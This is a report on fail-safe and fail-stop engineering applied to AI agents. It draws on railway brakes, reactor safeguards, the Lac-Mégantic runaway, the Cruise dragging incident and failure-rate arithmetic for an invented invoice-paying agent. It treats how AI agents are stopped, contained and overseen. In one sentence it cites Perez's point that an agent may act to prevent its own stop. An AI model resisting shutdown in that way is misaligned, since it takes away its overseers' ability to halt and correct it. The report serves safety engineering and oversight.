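# Fail-safe and fail-stop design for AI systems, and whether their failures limit themselves

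## What fail-safe, fail-stop and self-limiting mean

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that its own failure leaves it in a harmless state. Trains, lifts, boilers and nuclear reactors all depend on it. Engineers and lawmakers now ask whether AI systems can have the same property, because many of them send payments, change databases and run other programs, often with nobody approving each step. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes a safeguard for such systems modelled on reactor control rods and relief valves. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Both use terms from machinery, where the terms are easiest to learn.

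### The air brake, the control rod and the relief valve

In the simplest air brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to push a piston in each car, which presses the brakes on. If the pipe breaks, the train has no brakes. The Westinghouse system, which modern trains rely on, reverses this. Pressure in the pipe charges a tank of air on each car and holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, each car uses the air in its own tank to apply its brakes. A driver slowing for a station lowers the pressure, but so does a burst hose or a train that separates in the middle, so the brakes apply even if nobody notices the break.

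The property has limits. The tanks leak over some hours, so crews set hand brakes on a parked train. And if someone leaves a valve shut halfway along the pipe, pressure stays trapped behind it, and the rear cars' brakes stay off however hard the driver brakes at the front. The air brake is fail-safe against lost pressure but not against trapped pressure, so any claim that something is fail-safe needs to name the failure. An engineering standard of Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a fail-safe system as one that reaches a safe state, and remains safe, if it or a component "loses its activation energy", which leaves other failures outside the definition.

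Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor's chain reaction going. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut releases them and gravity pulls them in. A spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel exceeds a set level. The pressure then opens the valve and the vessel vents, whatever caused the excess. Unlike the brake, the valve guards against the failure of something else, such as the boiler or its controls, and if the valve itself rusts shut, it can't relieve the pressure.

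Leveson's *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006), a set of MIT teaching notes, calls a safeguard passive if it maintains safety by its presence and active if it must detect a dangerous condition and then correct it. The early Apollo missions had a passive safeguard, a path around the Moon that would carry the spacecraft back to Earth if the engine failed on arrival. Almost any safeguard written in software is active. Passive safeguards are more dependable because they rest on physics, but they restrict the designer, and often no passive option exists. In that case, Leveson says, the detectors must be extremely reliable.

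### Fail-safe, reliable and inherently safe

The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling, defines a fail-safe item as one "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. A safe state is a condition in which a system does no harm and can remain without further action. A car parked on the hard shoulder is roughly in a safe state, but a hovering drone is not, because its battery is running down.

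Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It differs from fail-safety, which concerns what happens after a failure, and improving one can worsen the other. A train that brakes at every serious leak is safer than one that doesn't, but it is also delayed more often. A straight air brake with an excellent pipe might work for years without trouble, but if the pipe breaks, the train has no brakes.

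An inherently safe design, by contrast, has no hazard to control. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of fireproof materials, which engineers prefer to flammable ones kept at a low temperature. The software equivalent would be an AI system that cannot send a wrong payment because it has no access to a bank account. A moving train's momentum is always a hazard, so its brakes can at best be fail-safe.

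### Three kinds of fail-safety in railway signalling

Electronic circuits have no natural tendency to fail safely. A dead transistor can leave a signal stuck at green as easily as at red, so signalling engineers have had to find ways to make circuits fail safely. EN 50129 sets out their methods. The 2018 text, in the edition of the Dutch standards institute, NEN (2018), requires functions at the two highest of its four safety levels to stay safe after any single hazardous random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version of the new edition, supersedes that text, but its list of significant changes does not mention the annex on managing faults. In the 2018 text, that annex describes three techniques.

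Inherent fail-safety relies on a single item and requires that "all the credible failure modes of the item are non-hazardous". This differs from inherently safe design because the hazard remains and only the failures are harmless. The designer lists the ways each component can fail and shows by physical tests, technical argument or simulation that none is dangerous. The designer may also justify treating a failure mode as not credible, for example because of physical properties, and then set its rate to zero. Microchip's *System Design Approach*, a chip maker's manual, gives the example of a transformer that keeps two circuits electrically apart. The isolation depends on the insulating material and the distance between the coils, neither of which changes in normal service.

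Much depends on which failures are judged credible, and that judgment can be wrong. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, caused several tonnes of helium to escape into the tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow substantially exceeded the maximum credible incident in an earlier risk analysis. Since physicists can misjudge the worst case for a helium leak, a list of an AI model's credible failures deserves some suspicion.

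Reactive fail-safety also uses one item to perform the function, but adds a check that detects a hazardous fault and forces the safe state, a step engineers call negation. The output can be wrong for a moment, so detection and negation must both finish before the hazard can develop. If the output drives a signalling relay that takes more than 100 milliseconds to switch, a check that acts within 100 milliseconds is fast enough. The check must be independent of the item it monitors, and if the check fails, the system must enter the safe state.

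With composite fail-safety, at least two independent items perform the same function, and any action other than the restrictive one goes ahead only if enough of them agree. Two computers, say, must both output "clear" before a signal turns green. Suppose the two fail dangerously at rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ per hour, and a test every $T$ hours reveals any fault. A fault in A then stays hidden for $T/2$ hours on average, and the chance that B fails within that window is about $\lambda_B T/2$. The same reasoning applies if B fails first. Adding the two orders gives the rate of double failures:

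$$\lambda_{AB} \approx \lambda_A \lambda_B T$$

If each of two computers has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and is tested every hour, a double failure happens about once in ten billion hours. That figure comes from multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a power surge or a shared programming mistake, disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If only one failure in a hundred disables both computers at once, double failures happen about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often.

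All three techniques address random hardware faults, such as those that appear when a part wears out. EN 50129 treats systematic faults, which are design mistakes that every unit shares, separately. This distinction matters for AI because a model that gives a wrong answer usually hasn't broken and is running exactly as its training left it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that traditional safety engineering assumes a responsible human operator to fall back on, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before operation, and that these assumptions no longer hold for AI systems. Their running example is emergency braking in traffic, which is a very open setting. A system that only pays invoices works in a narrower setting, and its designers can restore some of the assumptions by keeping it there.

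### Fail-safe design among the principles of safety engineering

Failing safely is one strategy of several. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, list 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and divide them into four categories. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, finds counterparts for all four in systems that learn from data. (This is Kush Varshney of IBM; the co-author of *Containment Verification* is Lav Varshney.)

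| Category | Conventional example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no inputs without a causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that bears twice its maximum load | Training against the worst plausible conditions as well as the average |
| Safe fail | Fuses, dead man's switches, boiler valves | A "reject option": the model gives no prediction and a person takes the case |
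| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide the operator; open code and data |

The reject option is the nearest thing in the table to an air brake, but Varshney describes a weakness in it. A model usually rejects a case when its confidence is low, and confidence is usually measured by how far the case lies from the boundary between two possible answers. That works where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the position of the boundary is close to guesswork, so a case can lie far from it and still get the wrong answer. Unlike a fuse, which is melted by the current it guards against, a reject option depends on the model's own estimate, which is least reliable in unfamiliar cases. Varshney's remedy for rare combinations of features is to send them to a person every time.

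Hansson explains why engineers combine several safety strategies even when one seems sufficient. Four of the Titanic's sixteen hull compartments could flood without danger, and its builders provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a new ship with a calculated chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. On this view, a fail-safe mechanism does not justify removing the other barriers.

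### Models, harnesses and agents

In this report, an AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text (often images too) and puts out text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, possibly billions of them, adjusted during training. Loading the same weights again creates a copy with all the original's tendencies to err.

A model by itself only produces output. A conventional program called a harness passes the model its input, reads the output and carries out the actions the output specifies, such as a web search or a bank transfer. An AI agent is a model combined with a harness, which lets it act through tools, accounts and other software. Moon and Varshney, who call the harness an "agentic framework", base their proposal on its being ordinary software. Engineers can specify its behaviour and prove things about it, which nobody can yet do for the model's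 learned behaviour. Perez defines an agentic system more broadly, to include credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users.

The invoice agent is an invented example. A company uses 20 copies of one agent to pay its suppliers. Each copy handles 50 payments an hour, averaging 500 dollars, so together they handle 1,000 payments worth 500,000 dollars an hour. Out of every 1,000 payments, the agent refuses 20 valid ones and proposes 10 wrong ones, with an incorrect amount or a forged invoice, for example. A check catches 6 of the 10, and the company pays the other 4.

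### Ways of failing

Engineers sort failures by whether they make harm more likely. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces the definition of a safe failure from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. The definition covers failures that trigger a protective function when nothing is wrong. The invoice agent's 20 needless refusals are of this kind, since they make suppliers wait but send no money to the wrong place. Halving them would make the agent more reliable but no safer. Its 10 wrong proposals are dangerous failures, and the 4 that get past the check are dangerous undetected failures. Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the checks catch in time, here 6 out of 10.

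It can be hard to classify a failure as safe or dangerous. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* gives the example of a toxic gas sensor with a small error. The failure is dangerous if the sensor reads slightly too low, because the alarm is less likely to sound, and safe if it reads slightly too high, because the alarm is more likely to sound. One could also argue that neither error counts as a failure if it stays within the sensor's rated accuracy.

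Several terms describe what a system does after an internal error. A fail-stop system halts before the error affects anything outside it, and other systems can detect that it has halted. Computer scientists have a formal theory of processors that behave this way. A fail-silent system simply stops producing output. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps at reduced capacity, because stopping would be dangerous, as with an airliner's flight controls. Sources differ on how fail-safe relates to these terms. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, treats fail-safe as a special case of fail-stop in which the system stops in a way that minimises further damage, and describes continued operation as much harder to provide. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) treats fail-operational, fail-silent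 and fail-safe as separate goals that a designer can assign to successive failures. One of its examples is a system that must keep working after every first failure and reach a safe state after every second one.

A safeguard can be fail-closed or fail-open. If the program that checks the invoice agent's payments crashes, a fail-closed design blocks all payments and a fail-open design lets them all through. The terms come from gates and valves. Electricians use them the other way round because an open circuit carries no current. Neither design is always right, and a lock on a fire exit, for example, should fail open.

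The hardest failures to handle are Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps producing arbitrary, plausible and possibly inconsistent outputs. For example, a sensor might send one temperature to the control room and another to the alarm. A burst brake pipe is obvious from the loss of pressure, but the invoice agent's wrong proposals arrive in the same format and at the same pace as its correct ones.

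One approach is to limit what the outputs can do. Rueß and Burton call the set of states known to be safe a "safety envelope", and they require any emergency braking manoeuvre that starts inside this set to end inside it. The term also covers the limits that keep a system within such a set. For an AI model, conventional software or hardware outside the model enforces these limits, whatever the model outputs. A simple example is a payment system that rejects any transfer above a fixed sum.

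A failure is self-limiting if its effects die out without anyone intervening. A fire in a metal bin usually is, unlike one in dry grass. Some nuclear reactors also limit themselves through physics, losing power as they heat up. Whether failures limit themselves depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for infections. For failures, R is the average number of further failures that one failure causes. If R is below 1, a chain of failures tends to shrink and end, but if R is above 1, the chain can grow until it has nothing left to spread to or somebody intervenes.

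Self-limiting and fail-safe are separate properties. If the invoice agent gets one amount wrong, no other payment is affected, so R is zero, but the money has still gone out. If one copy instead enters a forger's bank details in a supplier list that all 20 copies read, every later payment to that supplier goes to the forger, and R may be far above 1.

### Five conditions for failing harmlessly

The air brake deserves its reputation because five things are true of it together. Each of them could be false of an AI agent.

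1. A safe state exists. A stationary train does little harm and, with its hand brakes on, stays where it is. For the invoice agent the obvious candidate is a halted queue of payments, which is harmless only if nobody urgently needs the money.

2. Dangerous failures are rare, or something catches them in time. Most brake failures lose pressure and so stop the train, and crews test for the trapped kind before departure. The invoice agent lets through 4 wrong payments in every 1,000.

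3. The route to safety does not depend on the failed part. Each car brakes with its own stored air and needs nothing from the broken pipe. An agent that has to recognise its own mistake before it halts is relying on the part that made the mistake.

4. One failure does not bring about others. A burst hose on one train leaves the hoses on other trains intact. Copies of an agent share their weights, and they may read each other's output.

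5. The harm ends when the system stops. Once a train is standing still, its momentum is gone. A payment already sent stays sent, and, as Perez warns about agentic systems generally, a stop at one point may leave the activity running somewhere else.

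## Choosing the safe state and the way to reach it

A parked train with enough hand brakes on is in a safe state because nothing has to keep working to hold it there. To find out whether another system has such a state, an engineer asks, for each situation in which it might fail, what harm would remain once it stopped, what would have to keep working to keep it stopped, and what stopping would do to people nearby. The answers can differ from moment to moment for the same system. A lift can stop harmlessly at a floor with its doors open, but not between floors with a sick passenger inside.

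Stopping some machines doesn't make them safer. ISO (2006), a standard for emergency stops since replaced by a newer edition, exempted machines for which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk".

### The escalator, the process plant and the railway

Perez compares three kinds of machinery that are progressively more complicated to stop, starting with the escalator. Anyone can see the hazard and press the red button, and doing so generally makes riders safer. But the button stops the steps at once, which can throw riders off their feet. For ordinary halts, Washington's metro used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest gradually over as much as 60 inches. The transit authority did not publicise the emergency buttons because it feared pranks, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making the button easier to find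 helps people stop the escalator in time, but it also makes needless falls more likely.

In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting all power stops the cooling pumps, while the reaction may go on producing heat. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, for example by closing the feed first and leaving the cooling on. Sensors and valves can also run this sequence automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design them so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

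This arrangement can work even under attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. They found it because the controllers had failed into their safe state and shut the plant down, which the attackers had not intended.

On a railway, a stationary train is an obstacle, so stopping one train changes what is safe for the others. Perez quotes an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway that required the guard of a stopped train to go back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small explosive charges that went off under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Crews can now do this more quickly by clipping a wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system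 register a train there and turn the signals behind it to danger.

Whether a train should stop immediately also depends on where it is. If a passenger on a modern London Underground train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. At Holland Park station in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A halted train is in a safe state for the signalling system, but the people shut inside this one had good reason to think they were in danger.

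According to Perez, AI agents combine all these difficulties. Stopping one may require steps in a set order and the cooperation of several companies, and unlike a train, the agent may act to prevent the stop.

### Three categories of stop

Machine builders describe the act of stopping with three categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page of a robot maker's manual, sets them out:

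- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but it often isn't the safest choice. A heavy grinding wheel can keep spinning for minutes after it loses power, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it. However, category 1 relies on the motor and its controls, which may be the parts that have failed. The designer chooses between them by assessing the risks of the particular machine, as Schneider Electric explains in its summary of the emergency-stop standard.

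A category 2 stop is convenient because a robot arm holds its place on its path and can resume quickly, but the power stays on, so a fault in the controls could set the arm moving. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in danger and category 2 only for changes of operating mode.

The stop categories have rough counterparts in software. Killing an agent's process and cancelling its passwords mid-task resembles category 0. Letting it finish the current step before cancelling them resembles category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its accounts open resembles category 2, and people who press "pause" may believe they have stopped the agent more completely than they have.

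None of the three suits an airliner at cruising altitude. Its safe state is on the ground, and it needs working engines or at least working flight controls to get there, so the controls have to be fail-operational. The same constraint shaped the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes. The US aviation regulator could ground the fleet immediately only because aircraft already in the air could keep flying until they landed. Perez points out that the order took effect at once but let those aircraft continue to their "soonest planned landing".

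### Lac-Mégantic: a stopped train that did not stay stopped

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running. Its compressor supplied air to the locomotives' brakes. Unlike the brakes on the cars, these need a continuing supply of air to stay on.

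Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and a test to confirm that they could. The engineer ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so although the train stayed put, the test did not show whether the hand brakes could hold it alone. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, between 17 and 26 hand brakes were needed.

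Shortly before midnight the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions required. This put out the fire, but it also stopped the compressor, and air began to leak from the brakes.

According to the Board's measurements, holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 and the locomotives' air brakes, at full pressure, another 215,500, so at first the brakes had ample force to spare. An hour after the shutdown, the force from the air brakes had fallen to about 97,400. The total was then 146,000 pounds, just under what the slope required, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

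Two automatic protections could have prevented this. One was the ordinary train air brake, which is fail-safe against a burst hose but not against a slow leak, because the valve on each car responds only if the pressure in the pipe drops fast enough. Here the pressure fell by about one pound per square inch a minute. When the Board lowered the pressure in a test car's pipe by 80 pounds per square inch over 75 minutes, the car's brakes never came on.

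The other protection was a device that brakes the train if the driver stops responding. Cutting a locomotive's electrical power usually triggers it. On this locomotive, someone had connected the device directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters switched off the breakers, and it didn't apply the brakes. Five of the eight locomotives the Board examined had the same weakness. No rule required the device to brake the train when it lost power, so workshop inspectors had no reason to check whether it would.

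The locomotives broke away from the tank cars and stopped in two groups on an uphill stretch in the eastern part of the town. About an hour and a half later, while emergency crews were working below, the leading group rolled back down the slope and hit the other.

The train at Nantes needed a running engine to hold it, so it was not in a safe state even while it stood still. The Board describes a simple device that would have made up for this. It clamps to the rail and to the air hose, and if the train moves, it pulls the hose off, which triggers the emergency brakes. A paused AI agent can have the same weakness as the parked train. If the agent stays paused only while a monitoring program runs, it may start again when that program crashes or when a restart clears the pause.

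### Driverless cars and the "minimal risk condition"

A driverless car that can't continue its journey can usually stop somewhere, but not always in a good place. The industry calls the state it should reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. A related rule, UN Regulation No. 157, requires cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways to stop if the driver ignores a request to take over.

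These definitions leave open where the car should stop and whether it should move to a better place first. A driverless car got this decision badly wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

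Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of impact. It mistook this collision for a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped when it did because the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip and the software detected a problem with the car's motion. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

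Cruise's consultants found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre based on a wrong picture of its surroundings. The company's press staff also misunderstood what had happened. According to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, before the staff knew that the car had moved again, they drafted a statement that night that it had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

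Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said a car running the corrected version would have stayed where it was. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. But cars pull over because stopping in a traffic lane blocks ambulances and risks other collisions. San Francisco officials had complained about this, and Koopman suspects that the criticism encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. Cruise estimated that the fault would cause another serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Staying put would have avoided those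 injuries but obstructed traffic more often. Koopman's rule looks clearly right after an impact with something the car can't identify, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does much less harm than a second injury.

Remote help can be slow to arrive when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and added to the jams. According to Waymo, its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The outage caused so many requests that some cars had to wait in the road for an answer.

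A state that is safe for one unit may be unsafe for a fleet. One driverless car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but when a common cause makes much of a fleet wait at once, the cars can block roads that emergency services need, and the staff who could release them fall behind. This risk matters for AI agents because thousands of copies of one model may all stop for the same reason.

### What counts as a safe state for software

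Although software has no momentum, stopping it can cause harm, depending on who needs its output and what it is doing at the time.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI service to move the most urgent scans to the top of its radiologists' list. If the service stops, the scans arrive in the order in which staff took them. On a quiet night the radiologists may cope, but after a major accident a patient with a brain haemorrhage might wait behind dozens of routine cases. A bank that uses a model to screen card payments for fraud has to choose between failing closed, which stops customers from buying food or fuel, and failing open, which lets thieves use stolen cards.

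In both cases the service has no safe state of its own, but the hospital or bank may have one if it keeps a fallback, such as a nurse who sorts the scans or a set of fixed spending limits. Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent would not restore the water supply right away, because the plants would take days to recover.

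The available way to stop a system may also shut off much more than the problem requires. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. Businesses that had built either model into their work had to manage without it, even if all their staff were US nationals.

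An agent that acts on the world raises a further problem, because stopping it can leave a task half-finished. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses electrical faults in a fleet of driverless service vehicles. Before any command reaches a vehicle, conventional software checks it and may run it in a simulation. If a check fails, a supervising program takes what Nowaczyk calls a "safe-halt path", in which it sends no command, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person. If the agent is merely uncertain, the supervisor can choose a milder response, such as monitoring the vehicle or limiting its power.

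Doing nothing is a reasonable safe state here because the checks come before the action, but it is safe only if the vehicle can wait. If a battery is overheating, the person who receives the case has to act before the battery catches fire.

Once an agent has begun to act, stopping can be the worst choice. For example, an agent might be moving customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it. If it halts halfway, neither database is complete, and a program that reads only one of them will miss half the customers. Fixing this requires finishing the move or undoing it, so the halfway point is not a safe state.

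Nowaczyk's design guidance includes three ways to avoid such a position. A transaction groups changes so that either all take effect or none do. An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise repeats and carry out the request only once. A compensating action offsets a step that the agent can't simply undo, as a refund offsets a charge. With these in place, an engineer can mark the points in a task where stopping is harmless and have the agent halt at the next one. Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

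### Choosing a safe state for the invoice agent

The company that runs the invoice agent has three candidates for the safe state: pay nothing, finish the current payment, or hand over to a person. Suppose a warning appears, a clerk needs an hour to investigate it, and a clerk takes three minutes to process one invoice by hand. Each of the agent's 20 copies takes an average of 72 seconds per payment.

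| Choice | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing, from this instant | Up to 20 payments stop partway | Up to $10,000 in payments that may or may not have gone out; about $485,000 of valid payments late |
| Finish the current payment, then stop | The copies fall idle after little more than a minute | Up to $10,000 lost if every payment is going astray; nearly the same delay |
| Hand over to a person | One clerk processes 20 invoices in the hour | The other 980 wait, unless the company can find 50 clerks |

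The $485,000 is the value of the 970 valid payments that the agent would otherwise have made in that hour. But if suppliers charge 1 per cent a month for late payment, delaying all 970 for a day costs only about $160. In an average hour the agent also sends 4 wrong payments, worth $2,000. A halt saves that money only if someone finds the wrong payments before the queue restarts, because otherwise they go out a day later.

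The average doesn't show that some payments can't wait. A small supplier may need the money for wages that afternoon, so a halted queue is not a safe state for that supplier. Such payments should go to a clerk, who can handle 20 an hour. But if the agent's 20 needless refusals and the 6 wrong payments that the check catches also go to a person, those alone take 78 minutes of work for every hour the agent runs, which is more than one clerk can do. A company that plans to hand everything to clerks in an emergency, without checking that it has enough of them, would be in Waymo's position.

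Whether the agent should stop instantly or finish its current payments depends on the suspected fault. At the agent's usual error rate, letting 20 more payments through loses about $40 on average. Cutting them off partway could leave the company unsure which ones the bank has received, and if it sends them all again without idempotency keys, it may pay up to $10,000 twice. For most warnings, the agent should therefore take no new invoices, finish what it is doing and then lose its access to the bank account, as in a category 1 stop.

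If the warning suggests that a forger has changed the bank details in the shared supplier list, all 20 payments could go to the forger. The company should cut off access at once and compare its own records with the bank's before restarting. In either case, it needs to decide beforehand which suppliers cannot wait for payment, and to keep their correct bank details somewhere the agent cannot change.

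## Working out how often failures are dangerous

After choosing where the invoice agent should stop, the company still has to estimate how many wrong payments the agent will send before anything stops it. To make this kind of estimate, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, sort the failures by effect and assign a rate to each kind, as they have done for valves and relays for decades. With a learned model, sorting failures by effect still makes sense, but it is hard to list them all and obtain their rates.

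### Listing the ways to fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer takes one part at a time and writes down every way it could fail, what could cause each failure, how the failure would affect the whole system and what would reveal it. A pressure relief valve, for example, can leak, open too early or stick shut. The first two waste steam, and somebody soon notices. A valve that sticks shut has no visible effect until the pressure rises and it fails to open.

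Analysts often work through a set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than", so that they don't have to rely on memory. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, suggests doing the same for AI systems. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Applied to a payment, the guide words give no payment, too much, too little, too late and payment to the wrong person. Part of an FMEA for the invoice agent might look like this:

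| Part | Failure | Effect | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refuses a valid invoice | A supplier waits | The supplier complains |
| Agent | Adds a zero to the amount | An overpayment, unless the check stops it | The check compares invoice and order |
| Agent | Accepts a well-made forgery | Money goes to a forger | Nothing, until an audit |
| Check | Crashes and blocks everything | All suppliers wait | The queue stops |
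| Check | Reads a supplier list that a forger has altered | Forged bank details pass | Nothing, until a supplier asks for its money |

The company can draw up this table without knowing why the model misreads an invoice, because a payment can go wrong in only a few ways. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can go wrong in many more. Keeping an agent's task narrow therefore makes its failures easier to analyse and limits the harm they can do.

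TR 5469 also proposes an FMEA of the training process, in which engineers look for sources of bias and gaps before the model goes into use. If the training invoices include no credit notes, for instance, the engineers should find that out before a supplier sends one.

### The safe failure fraction

IEC 61508 separates safe failures from dangerous ones, then divides the dangerous ones into detected and undetected. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains this division for shutdown systems in the process industry. A dangerous failure counts as detected if automatic diagnostics reveal it during operation, and as undetected if it stays hidden until a periodic test.

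The safe failure fraction, or SFF, is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. With $\lambda$ for the rate of each kind:

$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_{\text{detected}} + \lambda_{\text{undetected}}}$$

The same arithmetic works for the invoice agent, although it isn't safety equipment. Per 1,000 payments, the agent needlessly refuses 20, makes 6 wrong proposals that the check catches, and makes 4 that the check misses, so its SFF is 26/30, or 87%.

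Now suppose that an update makes the agent refuse 100 valid payments instead of 20. Its SFF rises to 106/110, or 96%, although it still sends the same 4 wrong payments and five times as many suppliers have to wait. Lundteigen and Rausand point out this weakness, and doubt that the standard's writers intended anyone to raise the figure in this way.

The weakness matters because the standard uses the SFF to limit which safety functions a piece of equipment may perform. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, reproduce the limits. A complex element with no backup can reach at most SIL 1 if its SFF is between 60% and 90%, and at most SIL 2 if it is between 90% and 99%. The nervous update would therefore move the agent up a level, even though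 the change is useless. Improving the check until it caught 8 of the 10 wrong proposals would also move the agent up a level, and it would halve the losses, but it would raise the SFF slightly less, to 93%.

The standard can be partly defended because equipment must also meet a target for its probability or rate of dangerous failure, and extra refusals do not help it meet that target. The equipment's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any requirement. Even so, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, conclude that the SFF is "an unnecessary concept". They accept that a standard may need to require backup equipment to compensate for design mistakes, but would not base that requirement on the SFF.

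Coverage can mislead too. If the agent made 40 more mistakes per 1,000 payments, all obvious enough for the check to catch, coverage would rise from 60% to 92%, but the same 4 wrong payments would go out. The company should therefore track the number of wrong payments that go out. It should also make sure that somebody deals properly with the 6 mistakes the check now catches, because counting a detected failure as safe assumes a prompt response. If a clerk approves every flagged payment without reading it, all 6 become losses.

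### Devices that wait for an emergency

A shutdown device may sit idle for years, so its failures can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers measure the reliability of such a device by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work when needed.

Suppose that it fails dangerously and undetected at a constant rate $\lambda$, and that a test every $\tau$ years finds any fault. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. It then grows to about $\lambda\tau$ by the next test, so the average is half of that:

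$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If a device has 0.01 failures a year and is tested once a year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005, so it would fail to respond in about one emergency in 200.

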